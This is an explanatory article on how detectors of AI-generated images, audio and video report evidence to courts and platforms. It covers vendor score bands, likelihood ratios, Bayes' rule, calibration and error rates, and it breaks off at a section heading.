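# How detectors of synthetic media should report the strength of their evidence to courts and platforms

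## What do detectors of synthetic media report, and who acts on it?

Synthetic media are images, audio recordings and videos that AI has made or altered. The AI system that made or altered an item is called its generator. Midjourney generates pictures from written descriptions, Sora generates video, and voice-cloning programs can imitate a person's voice from a few seconds of speech. A detector is software that examines a media file for signs that it is synthetic. Banks use detectors to screen telephone calls, journalists to check recordings, social media platforms to screen uploads, and forensic examiners to analyze evidence.

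Detectors give these users evidence about whether a file is synthetic, in the form of a number, a word or a coloured picture. The users then have to decide what to do without knowing for certain. Forensic scientists in several other fields state the strength of a finding as a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the finding is under two competing explanations, but most detectors of synthetic media do not report one.

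### From file to label

Most detectors work in the same few steps. *QBFF* (Firc, Innan and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector of synthetic speech that follows them, although one version also contains a small quantum circuit. The software first cuts or pads every recording to four seconds. A large neural network turns the sound into a sequence of lists, each with 1,024 numbers describing a short stretch of speech. A pooling step then merges these lists into one list of 1,024 numbers, called features, for the whole recording. A much smaller network, the classifier, reduces the features to two numbers, one for "authentic" and one for "synthetic", and a standard formula converts the pair into a score between 0 and 1. If the score is above a set threshold, the software labels the recording "synthetic".

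A detector's score depends on the file and the detector's training, but a person has to set the threshold by judging which mistakes are worse. Firc and colleagues follow a public benchmark that treats accepting a fake voice as ten times as serious as rejecting a genuine speaker. That weighting may suit a bank's voice login, but a court would have no particular reason to adopt it.

Any threshold produces two kinds of error. The false positive rate is the share of authentic items that the detector labels synthetic, and the miss rate is the share of synthetic items that it labels authentic. (Speech researchers often use "miss" the other way round. In the *ASVspoof 5* (2024) benchmark, it means a genuine recording that the detector rejects.) Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases misses. The equal error rate, or EER, is the value of both rates at the threshold where they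 are equal. The best EER that Firc and colleagues report on recordings from outside their training collection is 3.97%, which means that at one threshold the detector mislabelled about 4 in 100 authentic recordings and about 4 in 100 synthetic ones.

The equal error rate (EER) is useful for ranking detectors. It is less useful for judging a single file, because detectors are rarely used at the threshold where the two error rates are equal, and because the EER is an average over a test collection, so it is the same for a file that barely crossed the threshold as for one that crossed it easily.

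### What present tools return

Reality Defender's *Media Detail*, the documentation for a commercial detector as it stood in November 2026, describes nearly every form of output in use. Several models examine each file, and each model gives a raw score, typically between 0 and 1, which the software converts to a 0-to-100 scale. The combined score falls into one of three bands: "authentic" from 0 to 44, "suspicious" from 45 to 55, and "manipulated" from 56 to 100. For some images, the customer can also fetch a heat map, a coloured overlay that marks the regions that most influenced a model's result. The software returns "not applicable" instead of a score if an image contains no face or only very small ones, or if a recording is shorter than 1.5 seconds, is too noisy or has more than one speaker. It returns "unable to evaluate" if the processing fails.

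The company's help pages for ordinary users describe the result differently. *Understanding your Results*, by Ben M, calls the combined figure a "final probability score" and adds a severity label from low to critical. It also explains a separate confidence scale, from minimal to high, which covers both how likely it is that someone manipulated the file and how much of the file is AI-generated. These are different quantities. A genuine interview with one cloned sentence should score high on likelihood and low on amount.

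The same company has also changed its score bands. In November 2025, Finn's *How do I interpret model scores (%) for image, video and audio?* told customers that an audio score up to 55% meant a real voice and that only scores from 65% upwards meant an AI-generated one. An audio score of 60% was therefore "suspicious" then and is "manipulated" now. The company may have rescaled its scores in between, but a customer with a 2025 report could not tell from the score whether it had.

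Other vendors use different thresholds. Hive's *Image and Video Detection* describes a tool that platforms can use to flag and remove content. The tool returns "confidence scores" for "AI-generated" and "not AI-generated" that add up to 1; the sample output in Hive's *AI-Generated and Deepfake Content Detection Playground* has 0.02 and 0.98. Hive recommends a threshold of 0.9 for images and tells customers to adjust it to their own use. An image with a score of 0.7 is therefore not labelled AI-generated at Hive's threshold, while a 70 from Reality Defender counts as manipulated. Both thresholds could be right, because a raw score has no fixed meaning across detectors. Hive's output also has an "inconclusive" field left over from earlier versions, but its value is always 0.

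Hive scores each frame of a video separately, so someone has to decide how many high-scoring frames are enough to flag the whole video. For AI-generated video, Hive recommends a threshold of 0.9 on any one frame. For face swaps, it recommends 0.5 on two consecutive frames or on 5% of all frames. Under a one-frame rule, a long authentic video has more chances of a false positive than a short one.

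Hive also reports any provenance record it finds in an image. A provenance record is information that accompanies a file and states where it came from, such as a watermark or signed metadata in the format of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A missing record proves little, because many cameras and programs never attach one and, as Hive warns its customers, anyone can strip out the metadata.

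Tools for forensic examiners tend to report results more cautiously. Amped Software's *Authenticate Update 40960* (2026) introduces a video detector for a program that the company sells to law enforcement agencies. The program plots each frame's score for "Compatible with known AI model" against a threshold, and draws a red border around the frame if the score exceeds the threshold and a grey one if it does not. In the company's demonstration clip, which joins authentic footage to a face swap, the score jumps at the join. Amped Software tells users to treat these results as screening and then look for traces they can explain, such as inconsistent shadows or perspective.

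### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio (LR) is the probability of the findings if the item is synthetic, divided by their probability if it is authentic. Values above 1 support the item being synthetic, values below 1 support it being authentic, and a value of 1 supports neither.

Suppose a detector labels 90% of synthetic files and 5% of authentic files "synthetic". When the finding is that label, its likelihood ratio (LR) is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18, meaning that a synthetic file is 18 times as likely to receive the label as an authentic one. The label "authentic" would have an LR of 0.10 / 0.95, or about 0.105, which favours authenticity by a factor of 9.5.

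It does not follow that the file is 18 times as likely to be synthetic as authentic. That depends also on how likely it was to be synthetic before anyone ran the detector. Bayes' rule combines the two, and it is simplest in terms of odds (a probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99; a probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1):

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

On a platform where one upload in a hundred is synthetic, the prior odds are 1 to 99, the posterior odds are 18 to 99, and the probability that a flagged file is synthetic is about 15%. Counting files gives the same answer. Of 10,000 uploads, 100 are synthetic. The detector flags 90 of them and 495 of the 9,900 authentic files, so 90 of the 585 flagged files are synthetic. In a lawsuit where the other evidence leaves the question evenly balanced, the prior odds are 1 to 1, the posterior odds are 18 to 1, and the probability that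 the flagged file is synthetic is about 95%.

The detector and the label are the same in both cases, and only the prior differs. A tool that reports a single percentage as the probability that a file is synthetic therefore has a prior built in, even if its makers never considered it. Lawyers do receive such percentages. *86% fake* (Zotovic, Pusey and Ramkissoon, 2026) objects to outputs such as "86% likelihood that this video is a deepfake" for a different reason, which is that the figure comes without context or alternative explanations, such as file compression. People disagree about whether a likelihood ratio would serve courts and platforms better.

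The usual score between 0 and 1 is not a likelihood ratio either. Negroni, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* that even after a formula converts such a score to an unbounded scale, it may lack the statistical properties of a likelihood ratio. Turning it into one requires a separate calibration step.

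Some speech detectors already report likelihood ratios (LRs), usually as logarithms. A logarithm of 0 is neutral, positive values support one explanation, and negative values support the other. An LR of 18, for example, has a natural logarithm of about 2.9. Fraunhofer IDMT's *Synthetic Speech Detection* (2025) describes one such tool for journalists. Phonexia's *Deepfake Detection* documents a commercial one whose values mostly fall between −10 and 10. If the logarithm is natural, a value of 10 means an LR of about 22,000.

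The documentation sometimes explains the scores incorrectly. Phonexia says that at a score of 0 both outcomes are equally probable, which is true only if they were equally probable beforehand. On the platform where 1% of uploads are synthetic, a score of 0 leaves the probability at 1%, and a score of 1 raises it to less than 3%. *dfa-global-v1 (Deep Fake Audio Detection)*, from the research institute SRI International, makes the same mistake when it describes log-likelihood ratios as "representing the probability that the audio is fake". It also explains that positive scores indicate synthetic speech, then a few lines later gives an example in which positive scores count as real. A user who followed that example would have read every result backwards. The example is correct in the documentation for a later version, SRI International's *dfa end2end v1*.

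### Discrimination and calibration

Discrimination and calibration are different measures of a detector's quality. Discrimination is how well it separates synthetic items from authentic ones, and calibration is how closely the strength of evidence it states matches the strength its outputs really have. Firc and colleagues explain that if a detector is calibrated, about 90% of the recordings to which it assigns a 90% probability of being authentic should be authentic. If it reports likelihood ratios instead, a value of 18 should occur 18 times as often among synthetic items as among authentic ones.

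A detector that gives every synthetic item a score of 0.55 and every authentic item 0.45 discriminates perfectly, with an equal error rate (EER) of zero. But it is badly calibrated, because anyone who reads 0.55 as a probability will mistake a near-certain result for little better than a coin toss. Conversely, a tool that always reports a likelihood ratio (LR) of 1 never misleads anyone about the strength of its evidence, but it is useless because it gives the same result for synthetic and authentic items.

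This also happens with real systems, though less starkly. SRI International ships its detector with two alternative final stages and tells users that one tends to discriminate better while the other is typically better calibrated, including on kinds of audio new to the detector. Firc and colleagues compared their quantum circuit with an ordinary component of similar size. In one set-up, on both test collections, the circuit slightly lowered the EER but worsened the log-likelihood-ratio cost, which penalises confident errors heavily. A buyer who looked only at EERs would have picked the version with the less reliable numbers. The EER depends on how a detector ranks the items, so a vendor could double every log-likelihood ratio, and with it the apparent strength of all the evidence, without changing the EER.

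### Who decides what

In court, the judge decides whether the jury may see a disputed recording and whether an expert may testify about a detector's analysis of it. In US federal courts, the expert's method must be reliable, and Zotovic and colleagues expect challenges to any proprietary detector that outputs a confidence score without an audit trail. If the evidence is admitted, the jury, or a judge sitting without one, weighs it with the other evidence, such as who made the recording, whether the original file survives and what witnesses remember.

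That other evidence supplies the prior odds, which forensic examiners are not supposed to assess. Slides from NIST, the US standards institute, quote the guideline of the European forensic institutes, under which the examiner assesses the value of the findings, "not opining on the competing propositions". Negroni and colleagues describe the same division of roles for detectors, in which the examiner supplies the likelihood ratio and the court sets the threshold according to its prior odds and how serious each kind of error would be.

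Detectors matter most when the parties disagree about whether an item is authentic. *Judicial Approaches to Acknowledged and Unacknowledged AI-Generated Evidence* (Grossman and Grimm, 2025) separates evidence that everyone accepts as AI-generated from evidence that one side presents as authentic and the other calls a deepfake. In the California case *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, plaintiffs without a lawyer submitted a fake video of a witness, and Judge Victoria Kolakowski became suspicious because the face hardly moved and the mannerisms seemed to repeat (Heaton, Cleary and Navin, *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts*). Heaton and colleagues also report that defence lawyers have begun to dismiss true recordings as fabrications. A detector's result may therefore expose a fake or support a genuine recording. Reported cases are still few, according to IBTimes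 UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026), although US judges are considering changes to the rules of evidence.

A platform handles millions of files, too many to weigh one at a time, so its staff decide in advance what will happen at each score. Software then applies the rule, and no person ever looks at most of the files. Each of Reality Defender's bands comes with an action, which is to carry on as normal, have someone take a closer look, or escalate. If a platform receives a million uploads a day, 1% of them synthetic, and removes everything the detector in the example above labels "synthetic", it will remove 9,000 synthetic files and 49,500 authentic ones each day, and miss 1,000 synthetic files.

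## Is a likelihood ratio better than a label or a percentage?

A platform that removes every file labelled "synthetic" treats those files alike, although the evidence against some may be much weaker than against others. The first argument for likelihood ratios (LRs) is that labels lose this information.

### What a label leaves out

The detector in the earlier example labels 90% of synthetic files and 5% of authentic files "synthetic", so the label has an LR of 18. Suppose that the scores above its threshold fall into three bands:

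| Score | Share of synthetic files | Share of authentic files | LR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above the threshold | 6% | 4% | 1.5 |
| Middle | 44% | 0.9% | about 49 |
| Top | 40% | 0.1% | 400 |
| All files labelled "synthetic" | 90% | 5% | 18 |

If the other evidence is evenly balanced, a file in the lowest band has a 60% probability of being synthetic, and a file in the top band 99.75%. Someone who sees only the label has to use the average LR of 18, which gives 95% for both files. The lowest band also contains four-fifths of the false positives, so when the detector wrongly labels someone's file synthetic, the file usually provided hardly any evidence against them.

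Morrison, Kaye, Balding and colleagues (2016), in *A comment on the PCAST report*, make the same argument about forensic comparisons in which an examiner declares that two samples do or do not "match". They also describe a cliff edge at the threshold. In the example, the label favours "synthetic" by a factor of 18 for a file just above the threshold and "authentic" by a factor of 9.5 for a file just below it, even if the LRs of the two scores are 1.5 and 1.4. Adding a "suspicious" band makes each drop smaller but creates a second cliff edge. Morrison and colleagues accept labels where the measurements are discrete and do not vary within a source, but detector scores are continuous and change when someone compresses the file again.

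### What a percentage assumes

A percentage keeps the differences between files, but it includes a prior. Zotovic and colleagues criticise a detector output that gives a video an 86% likelihood of being fake. An 86% probability is odds of 0.86 / 0.14, or about 6.1 to 1. If the vendor calibrated the detector properly on a collection in which half the videos were synthetic, the prior odds were 1 to 1 and the LR is also about 6.1. On a platform where one video in a hundred is synthetic, the same LR gives posterior odds of 6.1 to 99, or a probability of about 6% that the video is fake.

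The likelihood ratio (LR) implied by the percentage depends on the mix of real and synthetic videos in the vendor's collection. If 80% of the videos were synthetic, the prior odds were 4 to 1, and "86% fake" implies an LR of only 1.5. If 10% were synthetic, it implies an LR of about 55. A customer who does not know the mix cannot tell whether 86% is weak or fairly strong evidence.

With an LR, the customer supplies the prior and the cost of each kind of error. In the decision rule that Negroni and colleagues use, a decision-maker should treat the item as synthetic when

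LR > (cost of a false positive / cost of a miss) × prior odds that the item is authentic

If the two errors are equally bad and the other evidence is evenly balanced, any LR above 1 is enough. On the platform where 1% of uploads are synthetic, the LR has to exceed 99. If the platform also considers a wrongful removal ten times as bad as a miss, the LR has to exceed 990, which is higher than even the top band in the table.

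LRs are also easier to combine. If a voice detector gives an LR of 6 and a separate examination of the background noise gives an LR of 5, the combined LR is 30, provided the findings are independent under each hypothesis. Negroni and colleagues rely on this when they add the logarithms of the LRs from several detectors, each of which detects a different flaw in synthetic speech. Independence is a strong assumption, though, because two detectors trained on the same recordings will tend to make the same mistakes, and multiplying their LRs would count much of the evidence twice.

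### The prosecutor's fallacy

Suppose a defendant claims that a recording of a threat is a voice clone. A detector labels the recording "synthetic", and an expert testifies, correctly, that only 5% of authentic recordings receive this label. The defence lawyer then tells the jury that the recording has only a 5% chance of being authentic.

The lawyer has confused the probability that an authentic recording would get this label, which is 5%, with the probability that a recording with this label is authentic. Suppose the police took the original file from the caller's phone and two people overheard the call, so the odds of a clone before the test were 1 to 99, as on the platform in the earlier example. Even with the label, the recording would be about 85% likely to be authentic.

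This mistake is called the prosecutor's fallacy. Evett, Berger and colleagues (2017), in *Finding the way forward for forensic science in the US*, prefer the name "transposed conditional", because in their experience defence lawyers, judges and journalists make it as well.

Experts can commit the fallacy with an LR too. Evett and colleagues quote an example from a guide to DNA statistics for US defence lawyers, in which a mixed DNA profile was 4.73 quadrillion times more likely to have come from the suspect and the victim than from the victim and an unknown person. The correct statement is that the profile is 4.73 quadrillion times more likely if the DNA came from the suspect and the victim than if it came from the victim and an unknown person. For the detector, the correct statement is that the label is 18 times more likely if the recording is synthetic than if it is authentic.

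An expert who reports an LR can therefore avoid the fallacy with careful wording. But "86% fake" is already a probability that the item is synthetic, so rewording it doesn't help unless the expert also states the prior.

### Which two hypotheses?

"Synthetic" and "authentic" each cover several possibilities, and the LR depends on which of them the examiner compares. Lund and Iyer (2017), in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, write the LR as one weighted average divided by another. With two scenarios on each side, their formula is

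LR = (w₁L₁ + w₂L₂) / (v₁M₁ + v₂M₂)

L₁ and L₂ are the probabilities of the findings under two scenarios in which the item is synthetic, and M₁ and M₂ are their probabilities under two scenarios in which it is authentic. The weights w and v are the probabilities of each scenario if its hypothesis is true, and each pair of weights adds up to 1.

Suppose that a disputed video gets a score in a certain narrow range. Of wholly generated videos, 30% score in that range, and of authentic videos in which someone has altered one region with AI, 6% do. Only 0.2% of camera originals score there, but 5% of authentic videos do after a messaging app has compressed them and the sender has applied a filter. The LR can then take any of these values:

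| | Against a camera original | Against an authentic video, compressed and filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Wholly generated | 150 | 6 |
| Locally edited | 30 | 1.2 |

An LR of 150 is the wrong one to report if the video reached the court through a messaging app. If the court does not know which scenarios apply, the examiner has to weight them. With equal weights under both the "synthetic" and "authentic" hypotheses, the LR is about 7. If 90% of authentic videos of this kind have gone through compression and a filter, it falls to about 4. Lund and Iyer stress that these weights are prior probabilities. An LR therefore leaves the prior odds of "synthetic" against "authentic" to the court, but it usually includes priors that the examiner chose on narrower questions.

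The LR also depends on which generator is alleged. Suppose that 45% of videos from generator A score in this range, but only 1% of videos from generator B do. If the alternative is a compressed and filtered authentic video, the same score supports an allegation that someone used A (LR = 9) but counts against an allegation that someone used B (LR = 0.2). If the allegation doesn't name a generator, the examiner needs a weight for every generator that might have made the video, including any that are missing from the test collection.

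A court usually wants to know whether a person spoke these words on this occasion, but some hypotheses that are convenient for a detector do not match that question. Negroni and colleagues compare speech that is free of artifacts with speech that contains synthesis artifacts, which are detectable deviations from real speech. A genuine call may contain similar traces if the phone used AI to remove noise, and a very good clone may contain none that the detector recognises. If someone cut two genuine sentences together without AI, a likelihood ratio for "synthetic" would not address the deception.

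The remedy in other forensic fields is to settle the hypotheses before the analysis. *A response to “Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence”* (Gittelson, Berger and colleagues, 2018) recommends that the examiner settle them in discussion with the prosecution and the defence. Evett and colleagues add that the examiner should state the circumstances on which the evaluation is based and revisit it if they change. This is feasible for one disputed video in a lawsuit, but a platform has to choose one pair of hypotheses in advance for millions of files. Its hypothesis that a video is authentic should surely include compressed and filtered videos.

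### Whose likelihood ratio is it?

Lund and Iyer, two statisticians at NIST, object to an expert providing an LR for someone else to use. In the theory that justifies Bayes' rule as a guide to decisions, people combine their own prior odds with their own LR. The usual proposal for courts is that jurors multiply their prior odds by the expert's LR. Lund and Iyer argue that the theory does not support this. A juror who considered different scenarios, weighted them differently or chose another statistical model could reach a different LR.

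Lund and Iyer use simulated fingerprints to show how much the likelihood ratio (LR) can depend on the choice of model. A program compared 10,000 pairs of prints from the same finger and 100,000 pairs from different fingers, and gave each pair a similarity score. The highest score for two different fingers was 36. For scores of 37 and 38, Lund and Iyer could find a lower limit for the LR but no upper limit, because some of the models that fitted the data made such a score from different fingers arbitrarily improbable. A detector of synthetic media has the same problem when a file scores higher than every authentic file in its test collection, which is when the evidence seems strongest.

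Morrison (2017) replies in *A response to “NIST experts urge caution”* that the argument is a straw man, and Gittelson and colleagues agree. They accept that the expert's LR should not simply replace the juror's, but deny that anyone proposed this. In their account, the expert explains the LR and how it was obtained, the other side cross-examines the expert, and the jury accepts, rejects or adjusts the figure. They also worried about the practical effect of the objection, which a party in an Australian case had raised 11 days after the paper appeared. Morrison adds that a jury should decide whether to rely on an LR by considering the system's measured performance under conditions like those of the case, and can use a more cautious value if that performance does not impress it.

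These replies seem largely right for courts. They work less well on a platform, where software may multiply the prior odds by the vendor's LR without cross-examination or anyone to adjust the figure. The platform would then be making the substitution that Gittelson and colleagues call indefensible. It can reduce the problem by calibrating the detector on its own uploads, so that the LR rests on the platform's own choices.

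A likelihood ratio's dependence on its model is a more serious problem for synthetic media than for DNA. Slides from NIST attribute the success of likelihood ratios for DNA to a probability model that everyone can agree on, data on how common each genetic variant is, and a published literature. Lund and Iyer expect the least uncertainty for good DNA samples from few contributors. Detectors have no agreed model of how their scores should be distributed, and a software update can change all the scores.

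### A label with measured error rates

The main alternative to the LR is a plain conclusion with error rates. The US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) recommended this in *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016) for methods that compare features, such as fingerprints or marks on bullets. An examiner would report a "proposed identification" with the method's false positive rate and its sensitivity, the share of true matches it finds. For a detector, sensitivity is 100% minus the miss rate.

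PCAST also gave rules for calculating and reporting the rates. If a study finds no errors in 100 independent tests, the expert should tell the jury that the error rate could be as high as 3%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. The calculation should exclude inconclusive results. If a method gives 990 inconclusive results and 10 false positives in 1,000 tests, its false positive rate is 100% of its conclusive results, not the 1% obtained by counting all the tests. Excluding inconclusive results matters for detectors that return "suspicious" or "not applicable" for difficult files.

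Reporting a label with its error rates is closer to reporting a likelihood ratio (LR) than the dispute suggests. The LR for the label "synthetic" is the detector's sensitivity divided by its false positive rate, so 90% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate give an LR of 18. But that figure is the same for every file with that label, which is why Morrison, Kaye and colleagues consider PCAST's procedure an improvement on older practice but want examiners to skip the label. Evett and colleagues object more strongly and do not want an examiner to give a categorical opinion and then add the probability that it is wrong.

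PCAST also had a rule that a method is scientifically unreliable if it wrongly declares a match as often as 1 time in 20. *The Source and Soundness of PCAST's 5% Rule* (2017) criticizes the council for hardly explaining where the figure came from. A limit on one error rate is also a poor guide to the strength of evidence. The detector in the example, with its false positive rate of 5%, would fail this test even though its top band has an LR of 400. A detector that flagged 4% of authentic files and 8% of synthetic ones would pass with an LR of 2.

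But PCAST's caution about small samples is a good reason to be wary of large LRs. Suppose that 30% of synthetic files score above a certain value and none of 100 authentic test files do. The raw ratio is infinite. With PCAST's upper limit of 3% for authentic files, the ratio is 10. Justifying a ratio of 100 would take about 1,000 authentic files, none of them scoring above that value. PCAST also points out that in DNA analysis, human and technical failures may be hundreds of times as common as coincidental matches. If an examiner's errors, such as mixing up files or misreading the sign of a score, make 1 authentic file in 1,000 appear strongly synthetic, no LR above 1,000 is credible, whatever the software's output.

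### Is there a relevant population?

To calculate an LR, the examiner has to decide which authentic and synthetic items to compare the disputed one with. Morrison gives the example of a blond suspect and an offender whom witnesses describe as blond. The LR is very different if the relevant population is Stockholm's rather than Beijing's, so the expert must tell the jury which population the calculation used.

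One could object that synthetic media have no such population. Nobody has a complete list of generators or knows how often people use each one to deceive, and the mix changes from month to month. A forger can also choose a generator that detectors handle badly, or process its output to make it harder to detect.

Evett and colleagues answer a similar worry about forensic science in general. An examiner who finds material on a suspect's clothing would like a survey of similar people in the same place at the same time, but has only an older survey from somewhere else. "The perfect database never exists", they write, and a knowledgeable examiner has to judge whether the available data are relevant. This reply is reasonable for the authentic side of the ratio, because an examiner can record genuine speech on the same model of phone, send it through the same app and see how it scores.

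It is much less convincing for the synthetic side. An old survey of clothing probably still resembles what people wear, but an examiner may learn little from last year's generators about the one that made a new clip. Suppose that half of the synthetic files in circulation come from new generators whose output the example detector never flags. The detector then flags 45% of synthetic files instead of 90%, and the LR of the label "synthetic" falls from 18 to 9. It labels 55% of synthetic files and 95% of authentic ones "authentic", so that label favours authenticity by a factor of only 1.7 instead of 9.5. Uncertainty about generators is therefore a stronger reason to distrust a finding of "authentic" than a finding of "synthetic", at least while the detector's behaviour on authentic files is well known.

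The objection is also weaker when the allegation is about a specific generator, because the examiner can use that generator to produce as many reference samples as necessary. This is easier than surveying a human population. Where the objection does hold, going back to a bare label would hide the problem rather than solve it, and error rates would have the same problem, because PCAST requires test samples that represent the material in real cases.

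### Should the ratio have an interval?

People who accept LRs still disagree about whether an expert should give a single value or a range, because they hold different views of probability. If a probability describes a person's state of knowledge, the LR reflects everything the expert is unsure about, and an interval around it makes no sense. Gittelson and colleagues take this view of probability and conclude that an LR has no "true value" from which an expert could deviate. If an LR is instead an estimate of something in the world, it would vary from sample to sample, and the expert should report by how much.

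In *Calculation of forensic likelihood ratios*, Morrison (2015) simulated a population of 1,000 sources with known statistical properties, calculated the true likelihood ratios (LRs) from those properties, and compared them with the estimates that several methods produced from samples. Outside a simulation, nobody knows the true distributions except in trivial cases, so nobody can check a single LR this way.

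To go beyond an ordinary interval, Lund and Iyer propose that the expert calculate the LR under every model that meets a stated standard of plausibility, then repeat this with stricter and looser standards. They call the resulting set of ranges an uncertainty pyramid. Gittelson and colleagues agree that it is good practice to test how sensitive an LR is to the expert's choices, but reply that the choice of model for one set of data often accounts for only a small part of the variation.

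A wide range is also hard to use. With prior odds of 1 to 99, an LR between 5 and 2,000 puts the probability that a file is synthetic between 5% and 95%. Morrison suggests a compromise that both camps might accept, in which the expert uses a statistical model that gives more conservative LRs when the output would otherwise vary too much. The court then gets a single LR, which is closer to 1 when there is little data.

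For synthetic media, the reply from Gittelson and colleagues points to a danger in reporting intervals. If a laboratory tested the example detector on 1,000 synthetic and 1,000 authentic files, a standard 95% interval for the LR of the label "synthetic" would run from about 14 to 24. If half of the synthetic files in circulation came from generators that the detector misses, the LR would be 9, which is below the interval. Testing more files from the same generators would narrow the interval without moving it closer to 9. An examiner who suspects a new generator would do better to report both values, 18 and 9, with the assumption behind each.

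## How is a detector's score turned into a likelihood ratio?

Examiners can calculate the likelihood ratio (LR) of a label from just two error rates. A score can take any value in a continuous range, so its LR depends on how often scores near that value occur among synthetic files compared with authentic ones. Examiners estimate these frequencies from a calibration set, a collection of files of known origin, and fit a formula that converts any new score into an LR. The formulas in use tend to give similar LRs for middling scores but can give very different ones for extreme scores.

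### Why the raw score will not do

Most detectors use a formula called the softmax to produce scores between 0 and 1. These scores reflect how the network separated its training files and may be far too confident about other files. McCarthy, van Zandwijk and colleagues (2025), who infer from a phone's stored movement data whether its owner was driving or running, warn in *Forensic Activity Classification Using Digital Traces from iPhones* that machine-learning scores can be overconfident or underconfident. A score of 0.98, if read as a probability, gives odds of 49 to 1, and an LR of 49 if half of the training files were synthetic. But if 3% of synthetic files and 0.5% of authentic files in the calibration set score close to 0.98, the LR of such a score is 6.

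Scores near 1 also look more alike than they are, so examiners usually start from the natural logarithm of the odds, which is 4.6 for a score of 0.99 and 9.2 for a score of 0.9999. This gives an unbounded score, called s below, but its values have no fixed meaning until they are calibrated. Morrison (2024), in *Bi-Gaussianized calibration of likelihood ratios*, repeats an old slogan about calibration: "The likelihood ratio of the likelihood ratio is the likelihood ratio". This means that an LR of 20 should be 20 times as common among synthetic files as among authentic ones.

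An examiner could in principle skip the score and model the detector's features directly, but this takes a lot of data. Converting a single score requires estimating two parameters, while the typical voice-comparison model that Morrison and Poh (2018) describe in *Avoiding overstating the strength of forensic evidence* uses about 28 measurements and has 85,988 parameters to estimate.

Reducing a file to a score loses information, because two files with the same score get the same likelihood ratio however different their flaws are. Vergeer (2026), in *From specific-source feature-based to common-source score-based likelihood-ratio systems*, responds to critics who want forensic scientists to stop using scores for this reason. Systems that use the features directly should perform better on average but are harder to build, and even the weakest score-based system improves on the prior odds alone,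 provided it is well calibrated. *Reconciling common source, specific source, feature based and score based likelihood ratios* (2024) supports this with a general proof that new information, properly used, never raises the expected loss of the best decision.

In practice, the simpler method of calibrating a system's output afterwards is often more accurate. On measurements of glass fragments, one system calibrated this way had about a seventh of the error of the best direct model on comparable data. *Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science* (Vergeer, 2026) presents a direct model that narrows the gap to a factor of 1.5.

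### Two bell curves with the same spread

The simplest formula treats the scores of synthetic files as a normal (Gaussian) distribution, the familiar bell curve, and the scores of authentic files as a second bell curve with the same spread. The LR of a score is the height of the first curve at that score divided by the height of the second. Because the spreads are equal, the squared terms cancel, and the log-likelihood ratio (LLR) is a straight line:

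LLR = as + b

a = (mean of synthetic scores − mean of authentic scores) / variance

b = −a × (mean of synthetic scores + mean of authentic scores) / 2

The variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures spread. Negroni and colleagues tried this method and one other on their speech detectors.

Suppose synthetic files have a mean score of 3, authentic files have a mean score of −1, and both have a standard deviation of 2. Then a = (3 + 1) / 4 = 1 and b = −1 × (3 − 1) / 2 = −1. A score of 1, halfway between the means, has an LLR of 0 and supports neither hypothesis, although someone who took positive scores to mean "synthetic" would read it as evidence of a fake. A score of 4 has an LLR of 3, which is an LR of about 20.

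After the conversion, the LLRs of synthetic files have a mean of 2 and those of authentic files a mean of −2, both still with a standard deviation of 2. These LLRs are perfectly calibrated, because the means of the two bell curves lie half the variance above and below zero.

The formula's accuracy depends on the assumed shape of the score distributions, and the shape matters most where there are no data to check it. A score of 11 has an LLR of 10, or an LR of about 22,000. That score is six standard deviations above the authentic mean, where a calibration set of ordinary size has no authentic files, so the LR comes entirely from the assumption that the bell curve continues that far.

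A conversion should be monotonic, meaning that a higher score never gets a lower LR. Letting each curve have its own spread can break this rule and make the conversion much worse. If the standard deviation of the synthetic scores in the example were 1 instead of 2, the LR would rise to about 29 at a score of 4.3 and then fall. A score of 8 would have an LR of about 0.19, which favours authenticity, because the narrow synthetic curve drops to almost nothing before the wide authentic one does.

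Small calibration sets make the LR unreliable even if the shape is right. Morrison and Poh simulated two bell curves with means two standard deviations apart, as in the example, and drew 1,000 calibration sets, each with ten scores from each curve. The fitted lines scattered on both sides of the true one, and the scatter grew as the true LR moved away from 1, so the method could overstate evidence most when the evidence was strong.

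### Logistic regression

Logistic regression also gives a straight line but does not start from bell curves. Machine-learning researchers call it Platt scaling when they apply it to a classifier's scores. The software labels each synthetic file in the calibration set 1 and each authentic file 0, then looks for the S-shaped curve

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + βs))

that makes those labels most probable. Here p is the probability that a file with score s is synthetic, and the logarithm of its odds is α + βs. If the software gives the two classes equal weight, the prior odds are 1 to 1 and α + βs is the LLR. Otherwise the examiner has to divide the odds by the ratio of synthetic to authentic files in the set, as McCarthy and colleagues do.

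With enough data from two bell curves of equal spread, logistic regression finds the same line as the formula above. It works better than the formula when the scores have other shapes, which is why forensic scientists use it so often. But it still fits a straight line, so if the true relation between score and LLR is curved, some LRs will be wrong however many files the examiner collects. The line also continues past the last data point, as it does with the two-curve formula.

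It also fails when every synthetic file in the calibration set scores above every authentic one, which can easily happen with a good detector and a few dozen files. A steeper curve then always fits better, so the best slope is infinite and any new score would get an LR of zero or infinity. Morrison and Poh's remedy is to add two low-weight artificial observations at each score, one labelled synthetic and one authentic. A small total weight, equivalent to a tenth of a file, prevents the infinite slope. A larger weight reduces the slope further and pulls every LR towards 1. Morrison and Poh used a weight of five files and admit that the choice is arbitrary.

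The calibration files should be different from those that trained the detector. McCarthy and colleagues fitted their calibration to scores from the training data, though they tested the result on other people's phones. This is risky for a large network, which usually separates its training files better than new ones, so the fitted slope comes out too steep. The calibration files should also resemble the case. Barlow, Nini and Manino (2026), in *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification*, point out that nobody has clearly defined how close the resemblance must be. This leaves the expert to make a choice, which the opposing expert can then challenge.

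### Letting the data set the shape

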